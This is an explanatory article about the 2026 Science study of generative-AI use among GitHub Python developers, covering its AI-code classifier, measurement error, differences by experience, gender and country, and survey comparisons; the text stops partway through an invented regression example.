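# Who uses AI to write code and who gains from it: productivity, experience and economic value in the 2026 Science study of GitHub developers

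## What did the study examine, and what did it report?

*Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2026), published in the journal *Science*, studies how software developers took up generative AI (software such as ChatGPT or GitHub Copilot that produces text or code on request) and how their output changed as they used it more. The researchers collected code written in Python, one of the most widely used programming languages, from public projects on GitHub, the largest website for storing and collaborating on code. About 160,000 developers in six countries had contributed this code between 2019 and 2024. The researchers also trained a classifier, a model that labels a piece of code as written by a person or by an AI.

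Most earlier evidence on AI at work came from surveys and experiments. Surveys rely on self-reports, and some workers may play down their use of AI to avoid colleagues' judgement. Many surveys also cover only one country. Experiments measure cause and effect better because researchers decide who gets a tool, but they tend to be short and usually record only whether people had access, not how much they used it. Daniotti and colleagues wanted to measure each person's use over several years. Programming suits that aim unusually well because developers leave a dated public record of their work.

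### A small change to a Python project

GitHub runs on Git, a free program that tracks changes to files. A repository contains a project and its full history. Anyone can read a public repository, but only the owner and chosen collaborators can see a private one. Many public repositories hold open-source software, which anyone may use, modify and share.

Suppose one such repository contains a Python program that reads a year of temperature data and prints the average for each month. A developer who uses the program would rather see a chart. The developer does not have permission to change the project directly, so they make a personal copy, called a fork, and work there.

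The program already contains a function, which is a self-contained block of code that does one task. This function takes a list of readings and returns the twelve averages. The developer writes a second function that draws a line through them. Programming the axes, labels and colours from scratch would be tedious, so the developer adds a line of code that imports matplotlib, a library for making charts. A library is a ready-made package of code that gives a program a new capability. The program already imports numpy, a library for numerical work, so it now uses the two libraries together.

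To save the work, the developer makes a commit. GitHub's *About Git* compares this to taking a photo, because Git stores a snapshot of the selected files in the project's history. GitHub's glossary adds that each commit has a unique identifier, a record of who made the change and when, and usually a short message such as "Add monthly chart". The next morning the developer notices a misspelt label on the chart, corrects it and makes a second commit.

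The original project is still unchanged. To offer the chart to the project's owners, the developer opens a pull request, a proposal to merge the new code into the project. The owners can see which lines differ, comment on them, ask for corrections, and then accept or reject the proposal.

This episode contains two commits, one new function, one new library and one new combination of libraries. Daniotti and colleagues measure output in commits, so the chart and the spelling correction count equally, even though the chart may have taken an afternoon and the correction ten seconds. They judge AI use from functions, and they read new libraries and new combinations of libraries as signs that a developer is moving into unfamiliar kinds of programming. Their measure of output does not include pull requests, which other researchers use to study whether additional code ends up in finished software.

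### What AI coding tools could do between 2021 and 2024

GitHub released a preview of Copilot in 2021. Copilot works inside the developer's code editor and suggests how to finish a line or a whole function. In the example above, the developer might type a name for the charting function and a one-line description, and Copilot might propose the rest.

ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, popularized a different way of working. A developer could describe a chart in ordinary English, receive a complete function and copy it into a file, or paste in an error message and ask for the cause. GPT-4 followed in March 2023 and could handle longer and harder requests. With all of these tools, the developer still did most of the work of deciding what to ask for, fitting the answer into the project, running the program and making the commit.

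Later tools do more of the programming work. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) distinguishes three generations of tools: autocomplete, interactive coding agents and autonomous coding agents. Agents can edit several files and run the program to check the result, but they came into wide use only after 2024. The *Science* study therefore covers a period when developers mainly used AI for suggestions and chat, and its estimates may not apply to developers who hand whole tasks to an agent.

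### Authors and publication history

The study's four authors are all affiliated with the Complexity Science Hub, a research institute in Vienna. Simone Daniotti, who is also at Utrecht University, developed the main method. Johannes Wachs also works at Corvinus University of Budapest and the ELTE Centre for Economic and Regional Studies. Xiangnan Feng estimated how much US employers spend on programming. Frank Neffke leads the Hub's research group on transforming economies and also works at the Interdisciplinary Transformation University in Austria. Austrian and Hungarian public research funds paid for the work, and the authors declared no competing interests.

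Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues posted the first version of *Who is using AI to code?* (2025) in June 2025 as a preprint, a paper shared before a journal has reviewed it. They submitted the manuscript to *Science* on 19 June and posted a revised preprint in November. The journal accepted the article on 29 December 2025 and published *Who is using AI to code?* (2026) online on 22 January 2026 and in print on 19 February, in volume 391.

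*Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026), the dataset released with the study, includes each developer's commits and estimated AI use by quarter, with coded identifiers in place of user names. Researchers can use it to rerun the main calculations. It leaves out most of the underlying code, which remains in the public repositories.

### The sample

The published sample of 160,097 developers covers the United States in much more depth than the other five countries. For the United States, Daniotti and colleagues gathered all the commits that 100,097 GitHub users made to open-source Python projects. For China, France, Germany, India and Russia, they randomly drew 2,000 developers per country for each of six years, which gives 60,000 developers.

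These developers made about 31 million commits from 2019 through 2024. The study extracted 5 million functions from those commits and ran the classifier on them. That is roughly one function for every six commits, which is plausible because many commits, like the spelling correction above, contain no substantially new function.

The study estimates how AI affects output only in the US sample, not in other countries such as Germany or India. The yearly samples from those countries are enough to estimate a national AI share, the fraction of functions that AI wrote. To estimate changes in output, the study compares each developer with the same developer in other quarters, using the fuller US records.

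The sample also excludes private company code and every language other than Python, which accounts for about 17% of the code on GitHub by the estimate the paper uses. The preprint assigned developers to countries by the location in their GitHub profiles, so it missed anyone who left that field blank. In defense of the sample, the paper says that most commercial software relies on open-source components and that programmers use GitHub to build a professional reputation. It also notes that its AI share for the United States is close to the shares reported for coding at Microsoft and Amazon. That comparison supports the estimate of how much AI people used, but it doesn't show whether AI changed output inside companies by the same amount as in public projects.

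### The main results, and how they changed

By the end of 2024, AI wrote an estimated 29% of new Python functions by US developers. A developer who moves from no AI use to that level makes 3.6% more commits per quarter, according to the authors' model. The gain was 6.2% among senior-level developers, while early-career developers showed no statistically significant change. Both labels refer to years since a person's first recorded activity on GitHub, not to job titles. If the added commits are as valuable as other code and the pattern holds for US programming in general, the overall gain is worth $23 billion to $38 billion a year.

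Several of these numbers differ from those in the June 2025 preprint, which still circulate.

| | Preprint, June 2025 | *Science* article, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | about 200,000 | 160,097 |
| Commits | 80 million | about 31 million |
| Functions classified | 31 million | 5 million |
| US AI share, end of 2024 | 30.1% | 29% |
| Increase in commits at about that AI share | 2.4% | 3.6% |
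| Output gains split by experience | absent | central: gains only among senior-level developers |
| Annual value to the US economy | $9.6–14.4 billion | $23–38 billion |

The figure of 31 million counts functions in the preprint but commits in the article. The authors classified less than a sixth as many functions for the article, and they do not explain why in its main text. The estimated AI share barely changed, so it seems not to depend much on which version of the sample they used. The effect on commits is less settled, since it grew by half between versions. The dollar value more than doubled because of this larger effect and because the authors raised their estimate of what US employers spend on programming.

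The biggest change from the preprint to the article is the conclusion about inequality. In the preprint, Daniotti and colleagues had already found that newer GitHub users relied on AI more than veterans did. They reasoned that this would, other things being equal, narrow the productivity gap between junior and senior workers. This follows only if both groups gain about equally from the same amount of AI, and the preprint did not estimate output separately for each. When the researchers made that comparison for the article, the newer users showed no clear gain despite using AI more. The researchers now warn that AI may widen gaps in skill.

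The authors state the new conclusion more firmly in some places than in others. In the summary that accompanies the data files, dated one day before publication, they write that AI "widens, rather than closes, the skill gap". In Corvinus University of Budapest's *Generative AI gives seasoned developers the edge* (2026), Wachs likewise describes the gap as "widening, not closing". The abstract in *Science* uses only "may widen". The cautious wording fits the evidence better, because the study measured commits and the use of libraries, neither of which directly measures skill or pay.

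### The date of the 29% figure

The word "currently" precedes the 29% figure in the abstract of the *Science* article, but the data end in December 2024, more than a year before the article appeared. A reader who takes "currently" to mean January 2026 will wrongly date the figure to a time when coding agents had begun to change how developers work.

Some of the coverage made this mistake easier to make. Complexity Science Hub's *AI is already writing almost one-third of new software code* first dates the 29% to "early 2025", then a few lines later to the end of 2024. *AI is already writing nearly a third of all new software code*, in the trade magazine *Inavate*, repeats both dates. The Corvinus release begins with what AI writes "now" and gives the correct date later. It also puts the sample at around 170,000 developers, a number from the November revision. Masiero's *AI in software dev*,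 a report for the German technology site heise online, also says "now", although the same paragraph correctly gives the period as early 2019 to the end of 2024.

The estimate covers only Python functions that US developers contributed to public projects, so the headline wording "almost one-third of new software code" is also too broad. The same classifier gave estimates of 23 to 24% for Germany and France, 20% for India, 15% for Russia and 12% for China.

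## How did the authors measure each developer's use of AI?

Git records who made a commit and when, but not whether a person or an AI wrote the code. Daniotti and colleagues therefore trained a classifier to infer this from the code, using functions already known to be written by a person or by an AI. They then ran it on functions from GitHub and corrected the results for its mistakes. The method gives a fairly precise average for a large group of developers, but only a rough figure for any one person.

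### Alternatives to reading the code

Survey estimates of how common AI is at work vary widely. According to the San Francisco Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms*, worker surveys suggest that about 35% to 40% of US workers use AI on the job, while the main survey of US firms put adoption among businesses at only 5% to 7%. The bank's researchers attribute most of this gap to measurement. Developers in a survey would also have to report how much they used AI, not just whether they did, and few could recall what fraction of their functions AI wrote in the spring of 2023.

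Access records don't show how much anyone uses a tool, so a study that compares people with and without access averages heavy users together with people who never open it. Economists call the result an intention-to-treat effect, meaning the effect of offering a tool whether or not people use it.

Researchers can also look for developers who disclose their AI use, as *Self-Admitted GenAI Usage in Open-Source Software* (2025) does by studying explicit references to AI tools in software projects. A disclosure is good evidence that someone used AI, but a developer who says nothing may have used it heavily or not at all. The paper relies on disclosures on the grounds that generated code is "virtually impossible to distinguish from manually written code". If that were strictly true, no classifier could work, so the *Science* study depends on showing that the two kinds of code differ.

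### Matched examples of human and AI code

To train their classifier, Daniotti and colleagues needed code already known to be human or AI-written. For the human examples, they took functions that GitHub users wrote in 2018, before capable AI coding tools existed. But if all the human examples came from 2018 and all the AI examples were newer, the classifier might learn to separate old code from new code, and would then mistake human code in a modern style for AI code.

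To reduce this risk, the researchers added human-written functions from later years. These came from the HumanEval datasets, collections of programming problems that AI developers use to test whether a model writes correct code. According to the preprint, the researchers used about 4,000 human-written functions in total. The HumanEval functions solve short, self-contained problems, so they are a limited guide to how people wrote code for real projects after 2018.

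The researchers then made an AI counterpart for each human function, using two large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. For example, one model reads the temperature program's function for turning a list of readings into twelve monthly averages. It then describes in English what the function does, what goes in and what comes out. A second model receives only this description and writes a new function from it. The preprint lists GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini as the models used for the AI examples.

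This procedure produces pairs of functions that do the same job. Without such pairs, the human examples might mostly handle files while the AI examples mostly did arithmetic, and the classifier could score well by recognizing the task. Splitting the work between two models also matters because a model that rewrote the original directly might keep its variable names and layout, making the AI version look too much like the human one.

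### What the classifier does, and how accurate it is

The classifier builds on GraphCodeBERT, an existing language model for code that converts a function into a long list of numbers. The list summarizes the function's words and symbols, its comments, and its data flow (which variables get their values from which others). In the temperature function, for example, the monthly average depends on a sum, which depends on the readings. The researchers added a final layer that turns the list of numbers into a probability that AI wrote the function, then trained the whole model on the labeled examples.

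According to the preprint, the researchers trained the model on 80% of the examples and held back 20% to evaluate it. They trained for ten passes over the data and kept the version that did best on the held-back examples. The preprint describes no third set, so they may have used the held-back examples both to choose the best version and to report its accuracy, which would make the reported accuracy slightly too high.

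Daniotti and colleagues report an area under the ROC curve of 0.96. This means that if you pick one AI-written function and one human-written function at random from the test examples, the classifier gives the AI-written one the higher score 96% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and a perfect classifier 100%. The share of functions labelled correctly can differ from 96%, because it also depends on how high a score must be before a function counts as AI-written.

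Two other rates matter more for the AI share. The true positive rate is the fraction of AI functions that the classifier correctly flags, and the article reports an average of 0.95. The false positive rate is the fraction of human functions that it wrongly flags. Even a low false positive rate can greatly inflate the measured AI share, because people wrote most of the functions in the sample. In 2019, when nobody was using these tools, every flagged function was a false positive.

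### From the detected share to the AI share

The share of functions that the classifier flags is therefore not yet the AI share. It includes some human functions and misses some AI functions. If researchers know both error rates, they can work backward:

AI share = (detected share − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the classifier flags 32% of functions, catches 90% of AI functions and wrongly flags 8% of human ones. The AI share is then (0.32 − 0.08) / (0.90 − 0.08), or about 29%. As a check, if AI wrote 293 of 1,000 functions and people wrote the other 707, the classifier would flag about 263 of the AI functions and 57 of the human ones. That makes 320, or 32%.

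This correction partly addresses the skeptics' concern. A detector too unreliable to prove that a particular student cheated can still be good enough to estimate an average over a million functions. For that purpose, known and stable error rates matter more than very low ones.

Daniotti and colleagues measured the error rates on their own labeled examples, so the rates may be different in real projects. In the invented case, if the classifier catches only 70% of the AI functions in real projects, the same 32% would imply a true AI share of 39%. If it instead wrongly flags 12% of human functions, the true share would be 26%. The confidence intervals around the published curves reflect the number of functions in the sample, and a larger sample would not correct wrong error rates.

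The estimated AI share in the United States rises abruptly after the Copilot preview, after the launch of ChatGPT and after the release of GPT-4 and similar models. This timing gives some reassurance that the classifier is detecting AI use, because its input is only the code, without dates. Gradual changes in how people program could increase false positives over the years, but they would be unlikely to cause jumps at those moments.

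### A moving figure for each developer

To study output, the researchers needed an AI share for each developer in each quarter. The preprint explains how they built it.

The authors kept only functions in which a commit changed more than 80% of the lines. This avoids attributing a function that someone else wrote years ago to the current developer or to AI. It also excludes many small uses of AI, such as when Copilot completes two lines of an existing thirty-line function. The measure therefore captures whole functions better than the line-by-line autocomplete that Copilot was originally known for.

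Next, they sorted each developer's functions by date and averaged the classifier's results over a moving window of eight functions, applying the correction above. Many commits contain no suitable function, so the researchers gave each commit the AI share of the window closest to it in time. They then averaged these values over the quarter.

Eight functions give only a rough estimate of a developer's AI use. If a developer used AI for exactly 30% of functions in the long run and the classifier never made a mistake, about a quarter of the developer's windows would still contain one AI function or none by chance, for a recorded share of 12.5% or less. About a fifth would contain four or more, for a share of at least 50%. The typical error would be 16 percentage points. Classifier mistakes, at the invented error rates used above, would raise it to about 20 points.

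The correction can produce impossible values at this scale. With those rates, the formula gives an AI share of −10% if the classifier flags none of eight functions and 112% if it flags all eight. Such values are harmless in a national average, where errors in both directions cancel out, but they show that one window is a poor measure of one person's AI use.

### How noise weakens the estimated effects

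The study's regression compares each developer's output in quarters with more and less recorded AI use, but some of the changes in recorded use are due to chance. Suppose a developer's true AI share stays at 30% while the recorded share rises from 12% to 50%. The data would then show a large increase in AI use with no resulting increase in commits. Many such cases pull the estimated effect toward zero.

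In the simplest case, where the noise is unrelated to everything else, statisticians can say by how much:

estimated effect = true effect × variance of true AI share / (variance of true AI share + variance of noise)

If real changes in AI use and noise in its measurement vary equally, the regression estimate is half the true effect, so a real gain of 7% appears as 3.5%. Comparing developers with themselves over time makes the problem worse, because one person's real AI use may change by only a few points between quarters while the noise stays as large.

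Averaging over more functions should reduce the noise, so it should also increase the estimated effect. To test this in the preprint, the researchers took only developers with enough functions to fill a window of 20 and estimated the effects with windows of different sizes. The estimates were smaller with narrower windows for all three outcomes: commits, library combinations new to the developer, and library combinations new to the whole dataset. Because every estimate used the same people, differences between developers cannot explain the pattern.

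Using 20 functions throughout would make it harder to tell when someone began to use AI, because an occasional contributor may need a year or more to write that many. It would also exclude the least active developers. The preprint uses eight as a compromise. The released dataset, *Data from*, contains averages over 4, 8, 16 and 32 functions, so other researchers can try different choices.

In the published article, Daniotti and colleagues report that correcting for measurement error substantially increases their estimates, and they conclude that the published effects are likely lower bounds. The window test is good evidence that random noise shrinks the estimates, but the conclusion holds only if noise is the main problem, because other errors can push an estimate up.

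Suppose the classifier consistently misses half of the AI code in real projects. If a developer's true AI share rises from 0 to 40%, the measured share rises from 0 to 20%. If that developer's commits increase by 4%, the regression would link the increase to a 20-point rise in AI use, so the estimated effect of each point would be twice the true effect. The estimated gain at the average level of use would still be right, because the measured average would also be half the true average. But the estimated effect per point would be wrong for someone whose AI share is known from another source.

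A second risk is that false positives rise with certain kinds of work. For example, a developer starting a new project may write a lot of routine code that looks machine-made while also making many commits. The regression would then show a link between "AI use" and output even if the developer used no AI. The preprint checks for this with data from before 2022, when detected AI use should mostly be error, and finds no statistically significant link with output.

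### Newer models, real chats and edited code

All the AI examples in the preprint's training data came from OpenAI models of the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generations. Developers in the sample also used other companies' models, and those who used the 2021 Copilot preview used an older one. Daniotti and colleagues therefore tested the classifier on code from models outside the training set, which *Data from* lists as Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4.1 and o3. The classifier still worked, though somewhat less accurately, and retraining it on code from the newer models improved it.

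They also tested it on code from WildChat, a public collection of about a million real conversations with ChatGPT, and accuracy was again somewhat lower. This is the more relevant test for the 2019–2024 results, because people in real conversations paste in their own code and ask for fixes, so the answer may keep much of their style. In the training data, a model writes each function from a description. If the classifier misses more AI code in real use than in the training examples, the published AI share is too low.

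Neither test fully covers the edits developers make to AI-written code. A developer might ask ChatGPT for the charting function, then rename the variables, delete the comments and rewrite half of the lines before committing it. The classifier can only label code as human or AI, and its training examples are entirely one or the other. *HybridCodeAuthorship* (2026) criticizes existing benchmarks for assuming the same split, since company code increasingly mixes lines by people and AI, and offers Python files with interleaved lines as an alternative. The 29% is therefore best read as the share of new functions that still look AI-written when the developer commits them, and AI may have contributed to many more.

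### How well do other detectors hold up?

Independent tests of code detectors give mixed results, some of them very poor. In *Code Detectors Have a Half-Life*, Djire (2026) tested several detectors on 18 programming problems, each with one human solution and solutions from seven AI tools. One of the detectors was GPTSniffer. Daniotti and colleagues followed its design but used a newer underlying model. GPTSniffer labeled almost everything as AI-written, so its accuracy was 50% only because half of the examples in each comparison were AI-written.

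Djire takes this to mean that detectors become outdated as AI models change, but a change in the type of code seems at least as likely a cause. Djire's explanation fits the result poorly because GPTSniffer mistook human code for AI code, and the seven tools included ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot, which are not new. The test also included only 18 human solutions, too few to estimate error rates precisely.

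The *Science* classifier does not appear to have failed in this way. The preprint plots its estimates of AI use for 2019, when actual use was zero, and the average for every experience group lies between −4% and 8%. A classifier that flagged nearly everything could not produce that result. But 2019 is an easy test, because most of the human training examples date from 2018. False positives could be more common in 2024 if human programming style has changed since then, perhaps because people have picked up habits from AI.

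Larger benchmarks also find that detectors do much worse on unfamiliar code. *Droid* (Orel, Paul and colleagues, 2025) assembled over a million code samples and found that existing detectors failed to generalize to programming languages and types of software outside their training data. Simple prompts for more human-looking code also fooled most detectors, although training on a small number of such examples largely solved the problem. A follow-up with 2 million samples from 77 models, *AICD Bench* (Orel, Azizov and colleagues, 2026), judged detectors' performance "far below practical usability", especially on unfamiliar types of code and on code that people and AI wrote together.

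These benchmarks are in some ways harder than the task in the *Science* study. Some of their tests use programming languages that the detector was not trained on, while Daniotti and colleagues trained and used their classifier only on Python. Most of their human-written examples also came from GitHub, like the code they wanted to classify. Orel and colleagues say that they did not try to build the best possible detectors, and they cite an earlier benchmark, CodeMirage, in which detectors had F1 scores above 80% on code from AI models they had not seen in training. (F1 combines the share of AI samples a detector catches with the share of its flags that are correct.) So new models are a manageable problem, but code of mixed authorship remains a serious one and is more common in everyday programming.

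*AI Code in the Wild* (2025), a separate detection study, finds that AI code is concentrated in tests, documentation, boilerplate and the "glue" that connects parts of a program, while people still write most of the core logic. A developer's AI share may therefore rise because they rely on AI more, or because they are writing more tests that month. The 29% of functions attributed to AI may also account for less than 29% of the difficult work.

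### Could the errors differ between newcomers and veterans?

The study compares developers with short and long GitHub tenure, but the classifier might not be equally accurate for both. Newcomers may follow tutorials closely and write conventional, heavily commented code that resembles AI output, which would cause more false positives. Veterans may edit AI suggestions more thoroughly, which would hide more of their AI use. Either error would exaggerate how much more newcomers rely on AI.

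The 2019 estimates offer a partial check. They are all fairly close to zero, but their range of −4% to 8% is wide compared with the ten-point gap in AI use the article reports between the newest and the most experienced developers. Data from before AI tools existed can also reveal only false positives, not whether the classifier later missed more AI code from experienced developers than from new ones.

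Missed code would also affect the comparison of output gains. The article reports each group's gain at the same recorded AI share of 29%. If veterans' editing hides more of their AI code, a recorded 29% corresponds to heavier actual use among veterans than among newcomers. Part of veterans' larger gain could then come from using AI more rather than using it better. The regression compares each developer with themselves, which corrects for a constant quirk in one person's style but not for a tendency to hide a fixed fraction of AI code.

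The main text of the article does not give separate error rates by experience. *Data from* includes a file that lists functions with their true label, the classifier's prediction and the developer's experience, so other researchers can compare the rates for labeled functions. To learn how often each group's edited AI code escapes detection, they would need functions from real projects, by both newcomers and veterans, with a reliable record of which lines came from an AI. That data is harder to get.

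## Which developers use AI most?

Developers who were new to GitHub used AI the most. Daniotti and colleagues estimate in *Science* that in 2024, AI wrote 37% of the functions from US developers who had just joined the site and 27% of the functions from the most experienced. They found no significant difference in AI use between men and women.

In the preprint, Daniotti and colleagues estimate how developers' AI share differs with each year of GitHub tenure. Compared with the newest users, the share was about 5 percentage points lower for developers with five years on GitHub, 8 points lower at ten years and 10 points lower at thirteen or more. Each estimate has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so the last gap is probably between 7 and 13 points, and the small differences in the first three years could be due to chance. AI use falls gradually with tenure, with no clear cutoff between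 junior and senior developers.

The gap in AI use between the newest and most experienced users, 10 to 13 percentage points, is more reliable than the estimate for either group. The preprint's text gives 41% for the newest users and 28% for the most experienced, but its regression table implies about 47% and 36%. Both table values are above the preprint's national figure of 30%. One possible reason is that the regression averages over developers, so a person with ten functions counts as much as a person with a thousand, while the national figure averages over functions.

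### What GitHub tenure measures

Tenure counts from a user's first recorded activity. Because the data begin in 2011, someone who joined in 2008 is grouped with someone who joined in 2011, so the longest-tenure group is open-ended.

Years on GitHub can differ a lot from years of programming. The study treats a developer who wrote banking software on a company's internal systems for two decades and opened a GitHub account in 2024 as a newcomer. Someone who posted a school project at 15 and is now 25 has ten years of tenure, but perhaps only three years of paid work. Such errors mix experienced and inexperienced developers together, which would usually make the gap between them look smaller than it would with a true measure of experience.

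Selection could have the opposite effect. Some people may have opened an account in 2024 because ChatGPT had just helped them write their first program. Their AI share would be very high, but it wouldn't show how beginners in general work. The veterans are also a selected group, since they are only those who still contribute to public Python projects after many years.

The comparison also covers a single year, so it can't show that people use AI less as they gain experience. Developers who were new in 2024 learned to program with AI tools available and may still use them as heavily in 2034.

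### How much tenure predicts about one developer

In the preprint's regression, tenure explained only 0.8% of the variation in AI share between developers (R² = 0.008). The main text of the published article gives no equivalent figure.

That R² and the yearly averages imply that individual AI shares typically lie about 34 points from the mean, so a ten-point gap between groups is small by comparison. If the shares roughly follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen newcomer would have a higher recorded AI share than a randomly chosen thirteen-year veteran only about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the two groups did not differ.

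Some of this scatter comes from estimating each person's AI share from only eight functions. This noise lowers the R², but it doesn't bias the ten-point gap, because AI share is the outcome here. Even if noise made up half of the variation, tenure would still explain only about 1.6% of the real differences between people, so guessing someone's AI use from their years on GitHub would be barely more accurate than guessing the average for everyone.

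### Men and women

In the preprint, men's AI share was an estimated 1.5 percentage points lower than women's (standard error 1.6). The 95% confidence interval runs from about 4.6 points lower to 1.6 points higher. There could be a small gap in either direction, but the result is evidence against men using AI much more than women.

Daniotti and colleagues inferred gender from the first names that users display. For the preprint, they used Gender-Guesser, a program that looks up a first name and a country in a dictionary. It would classify Maria as a woman, but it may classify someone called Taylor, or someone who displays only a nickname, as "unknown" because it cannot assign a gender with confidence. They warn in the preprint that an inferred gender may not be the one a person identifies with.

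Wrong labels distort the women's average more than the men's, because women are a small minority in open-source software. If the program labeled 900 men and 100 women and got 2% of each group wrong, it would label 98 women correctly but also label 18 men as women. About one in six of the people labeled as women would then be men. A true gap of 10 points would appear as 8.4, so errors of this size would shrink a large gap but not hide it.

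The unknown group is a bigger problem. The preprint doesn't give the group's size, but it could be large. Vedres and Vasarhelyi (2019), in *Gendered behavior as a disadvantage in open source software development*, classified a name as male or female only if at least 90% of the babies given it were of that sex. They identified 194,010 women and 1,441,130 men, which left 6,163,370 users, or 79%, unknown. The share may be lower among the active US developers in the *Science* study. Vedres and Vasarhelyi also note that people can hide their gender more easily online than in person, so women who display a recognizable name may not be typical of women on the site.

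In the preprint, the AI share for developers of unknown gender was only 0.4 percentage points below that for women. This is mildly reassuring, but we can't tell from the group's average whether the men and women in it differ.

Most previous studies found that men use generative AI more than women, as Daniotti and colleagues acknowledge. The findings may differ partly because the studies cover different people. In a survey of all workers, men may use AI more partly because more of them have jobs that suit it, such as programming. Sampling only people who write public Python code removes most of that difference in jobs.

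The type of tool may matter as well. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, studied social scientists and found that general AI use was fairly even across groups. But researchers with typically male names used coding agents more than twice as often as those with typically female names, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic study finds men use AI coding agents more than twice as often*. The gap remained among researchers in the same discipline and at the same career level. The GitHub data mostly predate agents, so the equal shares of 2024 may not hold for agent use.

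### Countries

The AI share at the end of 2024 ranged from 29% in the United States to 12% in China, with Russia next lowest at 15%. India started late and caught up quickly from 2023. To explain the low shares in China and Russia, Daniotti and colleagues point to censorship and to providers such as OpenAI and Anthropic blocking access, although many users get around these barriers with VPNs. Wachs told the Complexity Science Hub that Chinese models such as DeepSeek might soon close the gap. The Chinese estimate is the least certain, because many programmers there use a rival platform, Gitee. Chinese developers who choose GitHub may have better access to foreign AI tools than others in the country, which would make 12% too high as a national estimate, but it could also be too low.

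### What developers report in surveys

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, groups respondents to its annual survey by years of work experience, which is closer to what most people mean by seniority than GitHub tenure is. In its *Developer Survey 2025* (2025), 55.5% of developers with one to five years of experience used AI daily, compared with 52.8% of those with five to ten years and 47.3% of those with more than ten. The ranking matches the *Science* result. Experienced developers were also slightly more likely to highly distrust the accuracy of AI output (20.7%, compared with 17.5% of early-career developers). In the same survey, 49% of daily users trusted AI, compared with 30% of weekly users, according to Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026).

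People still learning to code don't fit the pattern. Only 39.5% of them used AI daily, a smaller share than in any working group, and they viewed it less favorably than professionals did. Newcomers to GitHub include both students and recent hires, so the 37% figure may combine two groups with quite different habits.

The ranking may be different for agents. In an April 2026 poll reported in Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026), 52% of software architects, 40% of developers and 38% of students used agents daily. Architects plan the overall structure of a system and usually have long experience, so senior people may well have been using agents more than junior people by then, although job title is only a rough guide to experience.

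The respondents are not a random sample. Stack Overflow recruits mainly through its own website, blog and email list, so frequent visitors are more likely to take part (Our World in Data, *Share of professional software developers using AI tools*, 2026). Stack Overflow also changed the question in its annual survey in 2026, from one about AI tools in the "development process" to one about AI tools or agents in the respondent's role at work. Small changes between 2025 and 2026 may therefore reflect the new wording.

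A survey by the cloud company Fastly found the opposite ranking. In July 2025, Fastly asked 791 developers how much of the code they shipped (released for use) came from AI. Lehtinen-Vela reports in *Vibe Shift?* that 32% of senior developers said more than half, compared with 13% of juniors. According to TechSpot, senior meant at least ten years of experience and junior meant two years or less.

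| Measure | Less experienced | More experienced |
|---|---|---|
| AI share of functions, US, 2024 (Daniotti and colleagues) | 37% (new to GitHub) | 27% (longest tenure) |
| Use AI daily, 2025 (Stack Overflow) | 55.5% (1–5 years' work) | 47.3% (over 10 years) |
| Use AI at all, 2025 (Stack Overflow) | 85% (1–5 years' work) | 78% (over 10 years) |
| Say AI wrote over half of the code they ship, 2025 (Fastly) | 13% (up to 2 years) | 32% (10 years or more) |

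I put less weight on the Fastly result than on the other two because it relies on developers' guesses about their own code, and Fastly published it as marketing. Junior developers may also have more reason than seniors to play down their AI use. But the 19-point gap is large, and it doesn't necessarily contradict the *Science* study.

### Using AI and having it write your code

Seniors could include more heavy users of AI even if juniors rely on it more on average. In the Fastly survey, 32% of seniors and 13% of juniors were heavy users. Suppose, using invented figures, that AI writes 70% of every heavy user's code, 7% of the other seniors' code and 32% of the other juniors' code. The average is then 27% for seniors and 37% for juniors, the same as in the *Science* study.

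The same thing can happen with a question about whether someone uses AI at all. Suppose everyone writes the same amount of code. If nine out of ten developers on one team use AI for a tenth of their functions, AI writes 9% of that team's code. If only half the developers on a second team use AI, but for 60% of their functions, it writes 30%. The first team would rank far ahead in a yes-or-no survey but behind the second if a classifier measured how much of the code AI wrote.

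Asking developers whether they use AI has also become less informative as more of them say yes. The share of respondents using AI tools rose from 44% in 2023 to 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025, according to Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026). When nearly everyone uses the tools, developers differ mostly in how much they use them.

A rough calculation suggests that AI writes a larger share of newcomers' code mostly because the newcomers who use AI use it more heavily. In the *Science* study, the AI share was 37% for newcomers and 27% for experienced developers. In the 2025 survey, 85% of early-career developers and 78% of experienced ones used AI at least occasionally. If AI wrote the same fraction of code for every user, that difference in adoption would raise the AI share only from 27% to about 30%. The two sources cover different people and years, so this estimate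 is only approximate.

Developers who use AI frequently don't always put AI-written code into their projects. In its 2025 survey, Stack Overflow asked developers which parts of their work they did mostly with AI. Among those who named at least one, 54% chose searching for answers and only 17% chose writing code. A developer who asks a chatbot ten questions a day but types every function by hand would count as a daily user in the survey and have an AI share of zero on GitHub.

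The published dataset records AI shares and experience for each developer, so researchers could test part of this by counting how many newcomers and veterans had AI write more than half of their functions. The averages over 32 functions would suit this count better than the noisier averages over eight.

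## How does a developer's output change as AI use rises?

Daniotti and colleagues estimate in their *Science* article that US developers make 3.6% more commits per quarter when their AI share is 29% than when they don't use AI. The estimate comes from a fixed-effects model, a regression that compares each developer's output across quarters after removing changes common to everyone. It is harder to tell whether AI caused the increase, because developers chose when to use it.

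### The regression

The preprint gives the equation, and the article describes a model of the same form:

log(commits + 1) = β × AI share + developer constant + quarter constant + error

"Commits" is the number of commits a developer made in a quarter, and the AI share runs from 0 to 1. The model includes a constant for each developer and a constant for each quarter that all developers share. β measures how output changes with AI use after accounting for both constants, and the error term covers everything else.

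The researchers use logarithms because commit counts are very uneven. If one person makes 10 commits in a quarter and another makes 1,000, the second person's fluctuations would otherwise far outweigh the first's. On a log scale, going from 10 to 11 counts about as much as going from 1,000 to 1,100, because both are 10% increases. They add 1 to each count because zero has no logarithm.

In an invented example, Ana and Ben both contribute to projects in spring and autumn:

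| | Spring commits | Autumn commits | Spring AI share | Autumn AI share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 100 | 114 | 0% | 29% |
| Ben | 20 | 22 | 40% | 40% |

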